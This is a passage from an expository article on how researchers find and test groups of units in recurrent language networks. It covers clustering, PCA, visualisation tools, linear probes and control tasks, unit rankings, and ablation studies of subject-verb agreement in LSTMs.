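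Even a perfect ablation shows only that a particular trained network relies on a unit, not whether the network had to learn such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by penalising selectivity during training. One image network became over 2 per cent more accurate with less selective units, and another lost only about 2 per cent when selectivity was almost gone. Both networks were convolutional, and I don't know of a reason to expect the same figures from an LSTM.

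### Sentiment in transformers

Radford and colleagues could not say why sentiment ended up in a single unit. One of their guesses was that the gates encourage it. Since each unit has its own gates, the easiest way to preserve one quantity for a long time may be to give it a unit of its own.

Transformers, the non-recurrent networks behind most current language models, pass information between layers in a vector that has no such gates. This would fit with the results of *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), which found that sentiment in the GPT-2 and Pythia models lay mostly along a single direction spread over many coordinates, with positive at one end and negative at the other. The study also removed this direction while the model was running, a kind of test missing for the sentiment neuron. Accuracy on short film reviews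 fell from 100 to 62 per cent, where chance is 50. Removing random directions changed it by less than 1 per cent.

The direction doesn't hold all the information either. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the states of three newer models on pairs of texts that described the same event with a good or a bad outcome. Averaged over many pairs, the difference pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the tone or intended audience. In a typical pair, though, removing that direction left between 83 and 91 per cent of the difference's length. Some of the remainder presumably comes from the wording of the two texts, but part of it varied consistently with whether the writing was, for example, formal or casual.

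## How are groups of units found and drawn?

The tests of the sentiment neuron needed reviews already labelled as positive or negative. Probes need labelled examples too. Researchers often don't know in advance what a group of units might represent, so they also look for groups without labels, by checking which states resemble each other or which units are active together.

### A tree of words

In an early example that predates the LSTM, Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a simple recurrent network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 short sentences, such as "woman smash plate". A program generated the sentences from templates and a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word entered the network as a vector with a single 1 in its own position, so the vector for "cat" was no more similar to the vector for "dog" than to the vector for "eat".

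After training, Elman froze the weights, ran the stream through the network once more and stored the hidden state at every word. He then averaged the states for each word $w$ over its $n_w$ occurrences:

$$\bar{h}(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{t:\, x_t = w} h_t$$

This left 29 vectors of 150 numbers each, which he arranged in a tree by hierarchical clustering. The usual procedure joins the two closest vectors, treats the pair as one item, and repeats until all the vectors are in one tree.

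The main split in the tree separated verbs from nouns. The verbs then divided by whether they required, allowed or excluded a direct object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Foods and breakable things had their own branches. All these groupings came from word order. The network had no information about size, for instance, but the only animals the templates allowed before verbs such as "smash" were large ones.

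Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging alone can produce such a tree. A hidden state depends on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow similar words, so their average states will be similar even if the network has learned nothing. In response, Elman clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual states, and no occurrence of a word was placed in another word's branch. But a network with random weights might also pass this check, because all occurrences of a word share the same input. Comparing the tree with one from an untrained network would have been more direct. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* adds to the doubt by reporting that many different ways of clustering hidden units gave similar results, and that the clusters seemed to be implicit in the statistics of the training sequences.

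Elman's experiment with an invented word is more convincing. He replaced "man" everywhere with "zog", whose code was new to the network, and ran the new sentences through without further training. In the resulting tree, "zog" took the place of "man". Since the code was new, the preceding words must have determined its position. The trained network's state evidently encodes what kind of word is likely to come next. The result also confirms that much of a word's position in the tree depends on its context.

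The 29 averages hide any differences between occurrences of the same word. In the tree of individual states, "boy" at the start of a sentence mostly fell in a different cluster from "boy" at the end, and "girl" split in the same way. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already found something similar in a network trained on strings from a small artificial grammar. The network's hidden states held information about the whole path through the grammar so far, when this helped prediction. Neither kind of tree shows which state follows which.

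### A path through the state

To recover the order, Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, drew the state as a path that moves with each word. This network had 70 hidden units and read sentences with relative clauses, such as "boy who boys chase chases boy". Nobody can draw 70 dimensions, and Elman saw no reason to expect that any one unit would line up with a grammatical distinction. He therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the direction along which the states vary most:

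$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \operatorname{Var}(v^\top h_t)$$

The second component, $v_2$, is the direction at right angles to $v_1$ along which the states vary most. Each later component, up to $v_{70}$, is the direction of most variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The position of a state $h_t$ along component $k$ is $v_k^\top (h_t - \bar{h})$, where $\bar{h}$ is the average of all states.

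The second component marked whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which was in the training data. The two paths separated at the first noun and stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase". They came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer mattered.

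Components 1 and 3 together separated subject nouns from object nouns and the three types of verb from one another, while component 4 separated nouns from verbs. On a plot of components 1 and 11, a relative clause traced roughly the same shape as the main clause but in a shifted position, and a clause inside that relative clause was shifted again. The size of the shift indicated how deeply a clause was embedded, but became unreliable after about three levels.

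PCA orders its components by variance, which is a poor guide to how much they matter. The states vary less along component 11 than along any of the ten before it, and a routine plot of the first two components would have missed the pattern of embedding. The same problem arises in the invented table of units A and B from the start, where A − B marked quotations and A + B alternated between high and low. PCA on those four steps gives a first component of about 0.78A + 0.62B, which accounts for 76 per cent of the variance, but no cut-off on it separates the steps inside the quotation from those outside. The second component separates them perfectly.

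Searching the lower components for patterns has the same problem as choosing cells by eye, because 70 components give 2,415 pairs to plot and some could match by chance. Elman reports that the clause pattern held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, which makes a chance match unlikely. He also notes that PCA is linear. The network may combine the components non-linearly at the next stage, so the plots can give an incomplete picture of the computation.

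### Units that are active together

Elman's languages had fewer than 30 words. On large datasets, Strobelt and colleagues found that projections of the whole state did little to reveal readable patterns. Their tool, LSTMVis, starts from a phrase instead. The user marks a phrase from step $a$ to step $b$ and sets a threshold $\ell$. The program then selects the units that are "on", meaning at or above the threshold, at every step of the phrase:

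$$S_1 = \{\, j : h_{t,j} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b \,\}$$

$h$ can be the hidden state or the cell state. The user can also require the units to be "off" just before or just after the phrase. For "a little prince", requiring them to be off just before the phrase removes units that were already on.

Next, the program searches the rest of the text for passages with a similar set of active units. It computes a set $S_2$ for each candidate passage in the same way and ranks the candidates by the number of units the two sets share, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$. If two candidates tie, the one with the smaller union $|S_1 \cup S_2|$ comes first because it has fewer extra units. The program breaks any remaining ties by length and shows the user the top 50 passages.

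Suppose the phrase gives $S_1 = \{2, 5, 9\}$ and the text contains three candidates:

| Units on in the candidate | Shared with $S_1$ | Extra units | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9, 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 5, 9, 11, 14, 20 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The last candidate has no extra units, but it lacks unit 9, so it ranks below a passage in which half the active units are extra. The ranking therefore favours passages in which many units are on. Dividing the number of shared units by the size of the union would give scores of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.67, which would swap second and third place.

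Strobelt and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial language of parentheses, nested up to four deep, and digits that each equal the current depth, as in `(1(22)1)`. They marked `(4` at the fourth level and found several units that were on there. The best matches were other passages at level four, of various lengths. Nearby, the units were also on across an empty pair of parentheses, which suggests that they were not simply detecting the digit 4, which reveals the depth.

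They then examined a language model with two layers and 650 hidden units, trained on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, which is annotated for grammar. When they selected the phrase "a very marked improvement", the matches were all noun phrases, though they began with different words. When they selected "has invited", the start of a verb phrase, most of the matches were verb phrases.

Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" the hypothesis that the network distinguishes the two kinds of phrase. They intend it to provide clues for further analysis, and its search procedure cannot provide more than that. The search returns only the 50 passages most similar to the chosen one, so the user never sees how many noun phrases matched badly. The user also picks the phrase and the threshold, and can keep adjusting them until the matches look right. Because the program only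 reads stored activations, it cannot show whether the network uses the units it finds.

They therefore did a check outside the tool. They computed the set $S_1$ for every multi-word phrase in a labelled part of the collection, turned each set into a vector, and applied PCA. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into separate regions of the plot. PCA does not use the labels, so the separation cannot come from fitting them, and the check covers far more phrases than two searches. But they report no score for the separation. Noun phrases and verb phrases also contain different words, so a state that only identified the words would probably separate the two kinds of phrase too.

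### What a threshold removes

An on/off pattern drops the size of each activation. At a threshold of 0.3, units at 0.31 and 0.95 both count as on, while a unit at 0.29 counts as off. The pattern also drops the sign, so units at −0.9 and 0 both count as off. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the sentiment network, the new sentiment unit was low for positive reviews. A search that starts from a positive phrase and uses a positive threshold would miss that unit, although it is as informative as the original.

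LSTMVis can also miss units whose activation changes during a phrase, because a unit has to stay on throughout. The line-length cell that Karpathy and colleagues found falls steadily along each line, so a selection covering a whole line would probably exclude it. In the table of units A and B, neither unit stays above 0.3 at both steps of the quotation, so $S_1$ would be empty, even though A − B marks the quotation exactly. LSTMVis finds sets of units that each follow a phrase, and it can miss a signal that exists only in a combination of units.

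Such sets can be useful even when their members are hard to interpret individually. Strobelt and colleagues remark that single units were rarely meaningful in text, with a few exceptions for quotes, brackets and commas. They found the same in biological data. However, when they trained an LSTM on about 219,000 chords to predict the next chord in rock and pop songs, they found single units that turned on at the start of a familiar progression and off when it resolved. One such unit followed variants of I–V–vi–IV, a common pop sequence, even when their lengths differed.

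Strobelt and colleagues attribute this to the more regular long-term structure of chord sequences. That is plausible, and it fits the clean counters that Suzgun and colleagues found in networks trained on brackets. But Strobelt and colleagues show only three progressions, with one chosen unit for each, and do not report how many units they examined in either the songs or the text. Their remark is a useful observation from people who looked at many networks, but it does not measure how common readable units are.

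The tool's full plot also becomes hard to read when the state has more than 500 units. The team tried reducing the number of units automatically, but the results became harder to interpret once they lost their direct connection to the data.

### Linking units to words

RNNVis, a tool by Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, groups units by the words that change them. For each word $w$ and unit $j$, it calculates the expected response, which is the average change in the unit when the network reads the word:

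$$s_j(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{t:\, x_t = w} \left( h_{t,j} - h_{t-1,j} \right)$$

For an LSTM, RNNVis uses the cell state in place of the hidden state $h$. If a unit changes by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 on three occurrences of "buy", its expected response to the word is the average, 0.4. RNNVis describes each unit by the words with the largest expected responses in absolute value, so words that lower the unit's value count as much as words that raise it. This avoids one weakness of the top K contexts, which show only a unit's highest activations.

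The average can still mislead. If a unit rises by 0.5 on half of a word's occurrences and falls by 0.5 on the other half, its expected response is zero, the same as for a unit that does not respond to the word at all. RNNVis also plots the spread of responses to a selected word, which would reveal the problem. The expected response also measures only the change at the word itself, not how long the unit holds its new value afterwards.

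The expected responses form a table with a row for each word and a column for each unit. RNNVis treats the words and units as two sets of points joined by links, each link weighted by the unit's expected response to the word. It then groups both sets at once with an algorithm called spectral co-clustering, so that each group of units has a matching group of words. RNNVis draws each group of units as a block of small squares, which Ming and colleagues call a memory chip, and each group of words as a word cloud.

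In an LSTM with 200 units per layer, trained on the Penn Treebank, ten clusters of this kind matched grammatical categories fairly well. One word cloud contained prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by", and another contained modal verbs such as "would", "could" and "should". A third mixed adjectives, determiners and pronouns. Even the prepositions, a clear grammatical class, had strong links to two different groups of units.

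Units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. LSTMVis with a positive threshold could easily pick up one and miss the other, whereas RNNVis lists the verbs for both. However, each line between a word cluster and a unit cluster in RNNVis shows the average response over all their words and units. If two units with responses of +0.4 and −0.4 fall in the same cluster, they cancel out, and the line to the verbs becomes thinner or disappears. The view of this LSTM also omitted links weaker than 20 per cent of the strongest one, so strong responses with mixed signs might not have appeared as a link at all.

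Ming and colleagues also used the tool to compare networks, and found that a plain recurrent network's state changed much more at each word than an LSTM's did. They suggest this may help to explain the LSTM's longer memory. Because the comparison includes every unit, it avoids Madsen's objection to comparing one chosen cell from each network. But it compares the plain network's hidden state with the LSTM's cell state, which are different quantities with different ranges.

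The most practical result came from a GRU with 50 units, trained to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative. With two clusters, the display separated words by sentiment but left out obvious negative words such as "bad" and "worst". This led one of the experts working on the project to suspect that the network handled negative reviews less well. The expert then checked the training data and found about three positive reviews for each negative one. After the team balanced the data and retrained the network, the missing words appeared and test accuracy rose from 88.6 to 91.9 per cent, though part of that rise may be due to changes in the test set if the balancing affected it too.

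### Groups that form during training

All of these pictures show a network after training. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) introduced MM-PHATE, a method that also shows how the groups develop during training. Each dot in its plot represents one unit at one time step after one epoch (a full pass through the training data). The method describes each dot by the unit's activations on a sample of $p$ inputs, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

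It then builds a graph that links units with similar activations within the same time step and epoch, and links each unit only to itself across time steps and epochs. Finally, it simulates random walks along these links and places two dots close together if walks from them tend to reach the same parts of the graph.

The rescaling affects which units can form a group. If two rescaled units $T_i$ and $T_j$ have a correlation of $r$ over the sample inputs, the squared distance between them is

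$$\lVert T_i - T_j \rVert^2 = 2p(1 - r)$$

The squared distance is 0 between identical units, $2p$ between unrelated units, and $4p$ between units that carry the same signal with opposite signs. MM-PHATE would therefore tend to separate a pair that behaved like units 48 and 123. The rescaling also removes magnitude, so a unit's description would stay the same if all its activations doubled during training. The method subtracts the average at each step, so if a unit counted time steps in the same way for every input, its description would not include the count.

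Xie and colleagues applied the method to a 20-unit LSTM that predicted the direction of a monkey's reach from recordings of its brain activity. The plot showed the units reorganising between about epochs 40 and 90, mostly at later time steps. Over roughly the same period, accuracy on new data rose and levelled off. PCA and several other methods did not show this change in the units clearly.

The team also tested how well the plots preserved each unit's neighbours, by comparing its five nearest in the full activations with its five nearest in the plot. MM-PHATE kept 62 per cent of them, compared with 44 per cent for t-SNE, a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data, and 42 per cent for PCA. Three other methods kept about 29 per cent. Random placement would keep about 26 per cent, because each unit had only 19 possible neighbours, so those three plots showed almost nothing reliable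 about which units belonged together. Even MM-PHATE's plot lost more than a third of the neighbours, although the measure suits MM-PHATE, which builds its graph from neighbours of this kind.

Finally, they divided the 20 units into groups of 12 and 8 according to how widely each unit's dots spread over the time steps, and how that spread changed during training. The units in one group kept distinguishing between time steps, while those in the other gradually stopped. A smaller network built from the first group classified reaches much better than one built from the second, on both training data and new data. This makes it more likely that the grouping reflects a real difference in what the units contribute. Since the groups differ in size, a comparison with random groups of 12 and 8 units would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of units.

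## What evidence shows that groups carry syntax and order?

Clusters and projections suggest that groups of units distinguish nouns from verbs, or one kind of phrase from another, but they rarely come with a score. Probes on the whole state vector provide one, because the researcher can train them on part of the labelled data and test them on the rest. When the property is a number rather than a category, the probe omits the squashing function $\sigma$, and the score can be the correlation between its estimates and the true values. A high score can come from one unit with a large weight or from many units with small weights, so the score alone does not show how widely the network spreads the information.

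### Two ways to work out a sum

Probes can also help identify the procedure a network follows. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained GRUs with 15 units to read sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and give the answer. The sums used whole numbers from −10 to 10, and every operation had its own pair of brackets.

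They considered two procedures. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. At an opening bracket it sets the result so far aside and starts again from zero, and at the closing bracket it combines the two. The cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole sum and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It never sets a total aside, but it has to remember the signs in front of open brackets, because a minus before a bracket reverses the signs inside. For the sum above, the two strategies hold these values:

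| Strategy | After 5 | After 2 | After 3 | After 7 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| Cumulative | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |

The cumulative and recursive strategies both give the right answer, so distinguishing them requires looking at the network's state partway through the sum. Hupkes and colleagues trained a linear probe for each strategy on the states of their best GRU. Across 5,000 sums with nine numbers, two more than the longest in the network's training data, the probes' estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. The 0.52 doesn't necessarily mean that the network was partly recursive, because the two sequences agree at the start and the end, so a state that followed one would also partly match the other.

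Another probe predicted whether the network was currently adding or subtracting. It was at least 98 per cent accurate on sums of up to five numbers, and 93 per cent accurate on sums of nine.

The team had plotted each of the 15 units separately. Two of them changed sharply whenever the network had to switch from adding to subtracting, but the output layer gave one of these almost no weight. Another unit responded to minus signs and apparently to other things. Although 15 units are few enough to inspect individually, the plots did not show which strategy the network used.

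The cumulative strategy does not fit perfectly either. The probes did very well on sums that branch to the left, such as (((5 − 2) − 3) + 7), and badly on sums that branch to the right, such as (5 − (2 − (3 + 7))). A program that kept a running total should handle the second kind more easily, because all the brackets close after the last number and the program never needs to go back to an earlier sign. The network itself also made larger errors on right-branching sums, which may explain the probes' poor results, because a probe cannot read a correct total from a state that does not contain one. The probes' estimates also drifted a little at every symbol, whereas a true running total changes only at numbers.

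All of this evidence comes from decoding. The output layer reads the last state linearly, so the network must use a direction in that state for the total at the end of the sum. But Hupkes and colleagues did not change the state halfway through the sum to test whether the network relies on the running total at that point.

### Where a sentence loses its number

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), a later study involving two of the same researchers, did change the state. It looked at agreement between subject and verb in English. In "the average of the estimates is", the verb has to match "average", but the plural noun in between, called an attractor, can mislead the network. The study used an existing language model, a two-layer LSTM with 650 units, and counted a prediction as correct when the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

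They took 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, labelled every step by whether the main verb was singular or plural, and trained a separate probe on the hidden state, the cell state and each of the three gates in both layers. The probe on the upper layer's cell state averaged 91 per cent accuracy on sentences where the LSTM chose the right verb and 65 per cent where it chose the wrong one. In the lower layer the figures were 76 and 58 per cent. Probes on the upper layer's gates were nearly as accurate as the one on its cell state, at 86 or 87 per cent on sentences the LSTM got right.

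These probes worked best at the subject and the verb and less well in between. Yet the network usually chose the right verb, so it must have kept the number somewhere. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore trained one probe per step and tested each at every other step. If the network stored number the same way at every step, a probe from any step would work at all of them. In sentences the LSTM got right, the probes trained on the words between subject and verb worked at one another's steps, but the probes from the subject and the verb transferred poorly. The network seems to hold number in one form when it reads the noun and convert it into a more lasting form within a word or so. Someone who found the number direction at the subject and plotted it along the sentence could easily conclude that the network had lost the number.

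In sentences the LSTM got wrong, the probes were less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell clearly below 50 per cent, which suggests that the state now held the opposite grammatical number, most likely the attractor's. Giulianelli and colleagues interpret the drop as a complete loss of the information, but in that case a probe choosing between singular and plural would be right about half the time.

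They then used the probes to correct the network. After it had read the subject, they paused it, measured the probe's error $E$ against the true number, and moved the hidden and cell states of both layers a small step in the direction that reduced the error:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t - \eta\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial h_t}, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

For a logistic probe with cross-entropy loss, the step equals $\eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,w$. It moves the state along the probe's weight vector $w$, and it is larger the further the probe's prediction $\hat{y}$ is from the correct label $y$. The network then processed the rest of the sentence as normal.

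Agreement accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on natural sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on versions with the content words swapped for random words of the same grammatical form. The test set has only 41 natural sentences and 369 altered ones, so these gains amount to about three and 18 sentences. The effect on the state is perhaps better evidence, because probes at later steps also became more accurate, even on the gates, which nobody had changed directly. The probabilities of other words hardly changed. The direction therefore influences how the network handles the rest of the sentence.

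The correction needs to know the right answer, so nobody could use it to improve a working model. It also changes every unit at once, which leaves open how many of them matter. (Lakretz and colleagues later found individual "number units" in an LSTM.)

A network can also hold the right information and still get the answer wrong. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a bidirectional LSTM to recover the suffixes that mark case and number in Basque sentences. When the network predicted the wrong suffix, its state still contained much of the information needed for the right one. However, the probes had two hidden layers, with 100 and 50 units, so they may have computed some of this information themselves instead of reading it directly from the state. Hupkes and colleagues had used only linear probes for this reason.

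### Word class, length and position

Where an LSTM stores information also depends on the property being probed. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, trained LSTMs with 64 units on up to 16 languages and probed the hidden state, cell state and gates separately. For grammatical properties of the current word, such as its part of speech or its role in the sentence, probes of the input and forget gates were the most accurate and probes of the cell state were the least accurate. But for agreement, Giulianelli and colleagues found that the cell state did slightly better than the gates.

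The two findings are compatible. An LSTM computes its gates directly from the current word, so we would expect to find that word's properties there. The cell state mixes the current word with information kept from earlier words, which makes the current word harder to identify but preserves whether a subject five words back was singular or plural. Qian and colleagues could also partly decode the part of speech of neighbouring words, but less well as distance increased.

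They looked for the single unit in each component that best tracked the length of the sentence so far. Units in the cell state tracked it, much like the line-length cell of Karpathy and colleagues, but no unit in the hidden state or the gates correlated strongly with it. One unit can hold a count because a count is a single number. For grammar they had to use all 64 units of a component together, although they also plotted some selective units. One responded to determiners such as "a" even after they had shuffled the words of the sentence, so it was responding to particular words rather than syntax. Another was active on a preposition in its ordinary use, as in "lives in the area", but not when the same word belonged to the verb, as in "check it in", so its activity must depend on context.

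They found no strong correlation between activity and a word's depth in the grammatical tree. But for that test they averaged over all the units of a component, so opposite responses could cancel out, as they can in RNNVis. A probe for depth would have been a fairer test.

The training task also affects what the state contains. Qian and colleagues decoded parts of speech much less accurately from an LSTM they trained to classify sentiment than from their language models. When they inspected the sentiment model's 64 hidden units one by one, they saw no strong response to words like determiners.

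Translation models also encode order. Dalvi and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether a word came at the beginning, middle or end of a sentence. The most heavily weighted unit was easy to interpret, with activations that were strongly negative at the start, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. The model processes each sentence in both directions, which is presumably how it can represent the end before a left-to-right pass would reach it. The same position units were also near the top of the team's other ranking, which compares separately trained copies of the model. Shi, Knight and Yuret had reported in 2016, in a paper on why translations come out at the right length, that word position is important in translation models.

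### How many units does a property need?

Dalvi and colleagues ranked units for a whole task, such as tagging every word with its part of speech, by training a linear probe with one weight for each pair of unit and tag. They used both penalties described earlier, on absolute and squared weights, a combination called an elastic net. For each tag, they sorted the units by the size of their weights and selected the fewest that made up a given share of the total. If a tag's weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first unit makes up 40 per cent and the first two make up 70. They started with a very small share and listed the units selected for all tags, then repeatedly raised the share and added the newly selected units until every unit was ranked.

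Ranking units by weight is fair only if the units vary by similar amounts, because a unit that varies between −0.1 and 0.1 needs ten times the weight of one that varies between −1 and 1 to have the same effect.

For each tag, Dalvi and colleagues then counted the units that held a quarter of the weight. Months needed only a couple of units, while nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen. Full stops, question adverbs such as "when", and German postpositions needed fewer than ten. These differences may reflect the number of words in each category rather than its complexity. There are only twelve months but many thousands of nouns, so a unit that responds to a handful of words can cover much of the month category but few of the nouns. Related tags also shared units. All forms of adjectives had some in common, while comparatives and superlatives had others of their own.

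The retrained probes for English parts of speech described earlier were part of a larger comparison. In the table, 10 per cent means roughly 200 units, and the baseline assigns each word its most common tag.

| Task | Baseline | All units | Top 10% | Top 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts of speech | 91.6% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 91.2% | 87.2% |
| French parts of speech | 92.8% | 93.2% | 88.4% | 91.1% | 81.8% |
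| German parts of speech | 89.3% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| English word meanings | 84.2% | 90.1% | 85.6% | 87.8% | 80.8% |
| German word forms | 83.7% | 87.3% | 79.3% | 83.5% | 80.5% |

As Dalvi and colleagues say, a fifth of the units keeps most of the accuracy in every row. But a fifth of the units beats the baseline, a simple list of words and tags, only for German parts of speech and English word meanings. Even the full state of the French model beats it by just 0.4 points. A probe can fall short of the baseline overall and still use context on words like "play", which can be a noun or a verb. Accuracy on those words alone would be better evidence about syntax than the averages are.

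Dalvi and colleagues also compared the translation models with LSTM language models. On average, the top tenth of the units beat the bottom tenth by 12.8 points in the translation models and by 25.5 points in the language models, so translation seems to spread the information more evenly. They note that the difference could be due to the networks' design, since the language models read in only one direction.

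### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe for parts of speech can score well by learning in training that a word such as "walk" is usually a verb. The state then needs to encode only which word it is, because the probe has learned the grammar itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

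Their control task is the comparison with random labels described earlier. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the task for parts of speech. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which then labels every occurrence of that word in the texts, so "walk" might become a pronoun everywhere. Selectivity, which here describes a probe and not a unit, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

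On parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang's linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers and about as accurate. On the harder task of finding which words depend on which, the probes with hidden layers were more accurate, and redesigning them made them more selective but slightly less accurate. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, often did not help.

The studies of recurrent networks above predate this test, and the objection affects some more than others. Hupkes and colleagues' probe for the running total had 15 weights and a constant, far too few to memorise thousands of sums. Giulianelli and colleagues could decode whether the subject was singular or plural while the network was reading other words, when memorising the current word would help little. The objection is strongest against the part-of-speech results of Qian and of Dalvi, because the current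 word nearly determines its part of speech.

Control tasks have a weakness too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through prompts. It scored about 94 per cent on real parts of speech and 74.48 per cent on random ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a state cannot contain the information for a random label. The objection seems right, since the random label depends only on the word. If a state identifies words very precisely, even a modest probe can look up the label, and the low selectivity then reflects the quality of the state as much as the strength of the probe.

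More recent work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) recorded states along the written reasoning of two transformers and trained probes to predict which of those states would make activation patching succeed. Patching succeeded more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The other shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which kept position equally informative but removed any other link between states and labels. The study measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average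 of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

The same controls would suit recurrent networks, where many properties change with time. For example, the nesting depth of a balanced string of brackets is zero at both ends, so a probe could partly predict depth from a count of steps, without any record of the brackets.

### Good classifiers and poor rankings

Retraining a probe on the top units, as Dalvi and colleagues did, tests the ranking and the probe together. Antverg and Belinkov separated them by exchanging rankings between probes. They compared the linear ranking with one from a Gaussian probe, which assumes that each unit's values follow a bell curve and adds the most helpful unit at each step. They also introduced a ranking without a probe, called Probeless, which for a property with two values is just the difference between a unit's averages:

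$$r_j = \left| \bar{h}_j(\text{singular}) - \bar{h}_j(\text{plural}) \right|$$

They ran 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer on multilingual BERT. In about half of them, good rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones with either probe, as one would hope. In many of the others, one probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the other probe with its own best ranking. The Gaussian probe often won this way, and its lower selectivity suggests that it was memorising words. Yet its ranking was good for small sets of units, where the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

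Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* that a probe's accuracy reveals little about how well its units were chosen. On parts of speech in BERT, a linear classifier averaged 81 per cent with 30 units picked at random and 92 per cent with 100. Choosing the units with the best ranking method raised these figures to 95 and 98 per cent.

Fan and colleagues propose judging a ranking of units by how far it agrees with other rankings. Of the six methods compared, Probeless overlapped most with the rest, averaging 0.269, where identical sets score 1 and random choices scored 0.021. But agreement is a doubtful measure of correctness, because three of the methods were linear probes that differed only in their penalties and could be expected to agree with one another even when they were wrong.

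Antverg and Belinkov then tested which units the model uses. Setting units to zero told them little, because in most cases they could remove about 400 of the 768 units in an early layer without changing the output. It worked better to move the top-ranked units from their average for one value of a property towards their average for another, such as from masculine to feminine. For Spanish gender, moving 50 units in the early layer made the model produce the same word with the wrong gender 37 per cent of the time, while setting 50 units to zero never did. Probeless, usually the weakest ranking in the probing tests, was usually the best at finding units that changed the output in this way.

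These figures may not carry over to an LSTM, where a change to one unit also affects every later step. Some direct evidence for LSTMs comes from *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, in which Xin, Lin and Yu (2019) measured how sensitive each unit was to each label the network had to predict. Removing an arbitrary unit made little difference to overall accuracy, but removing units that specialised in a label significantly reduced accuracy on that label. This fits with Dalvi and colleagues' preliminary experiments on translation models, where changing the units for verb tense could control whether the output was in the present or the past.

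## How do single units and groups share the work of subject-verb agreement?

Giulianelli and colleagues could decode a subject's number from an LSTM's state, and they improved agreement by moving the state along the probe's direction. Each of their probes read hundreds of units at once, so the results did not show how many of those units the network needed. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied the same published English model by removing units one at a time and by decoding number from large groups of units.

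The model has two layers of 650 LSTM units and learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. Subject-verb agreement became a standard task for evaluating such networks after *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) used it to test whether they learn syntax from plain text. After "the boy near the cars", for example, the network has to give "greets" a higher probability than "greet".

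Lakretz and colleagues generated their sentences from templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. In the easier templates, the verb follows the subject directly or after a few adverbs. In the harder ones, a phrase such as "near the cars" adds an attractor.

### Removing units one at a time

The study fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero in turn and repeated the tests. The table gives accuracy for some of the templates. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

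| Example | All units | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100% | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Units 776 and 988 were the only ones whose removal consistently brought accuracy close to chance when the attractor differed from the subject in number. Removing 776 impaired agreement with plural subjects and removing 988 impaired it with singular ones, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit.

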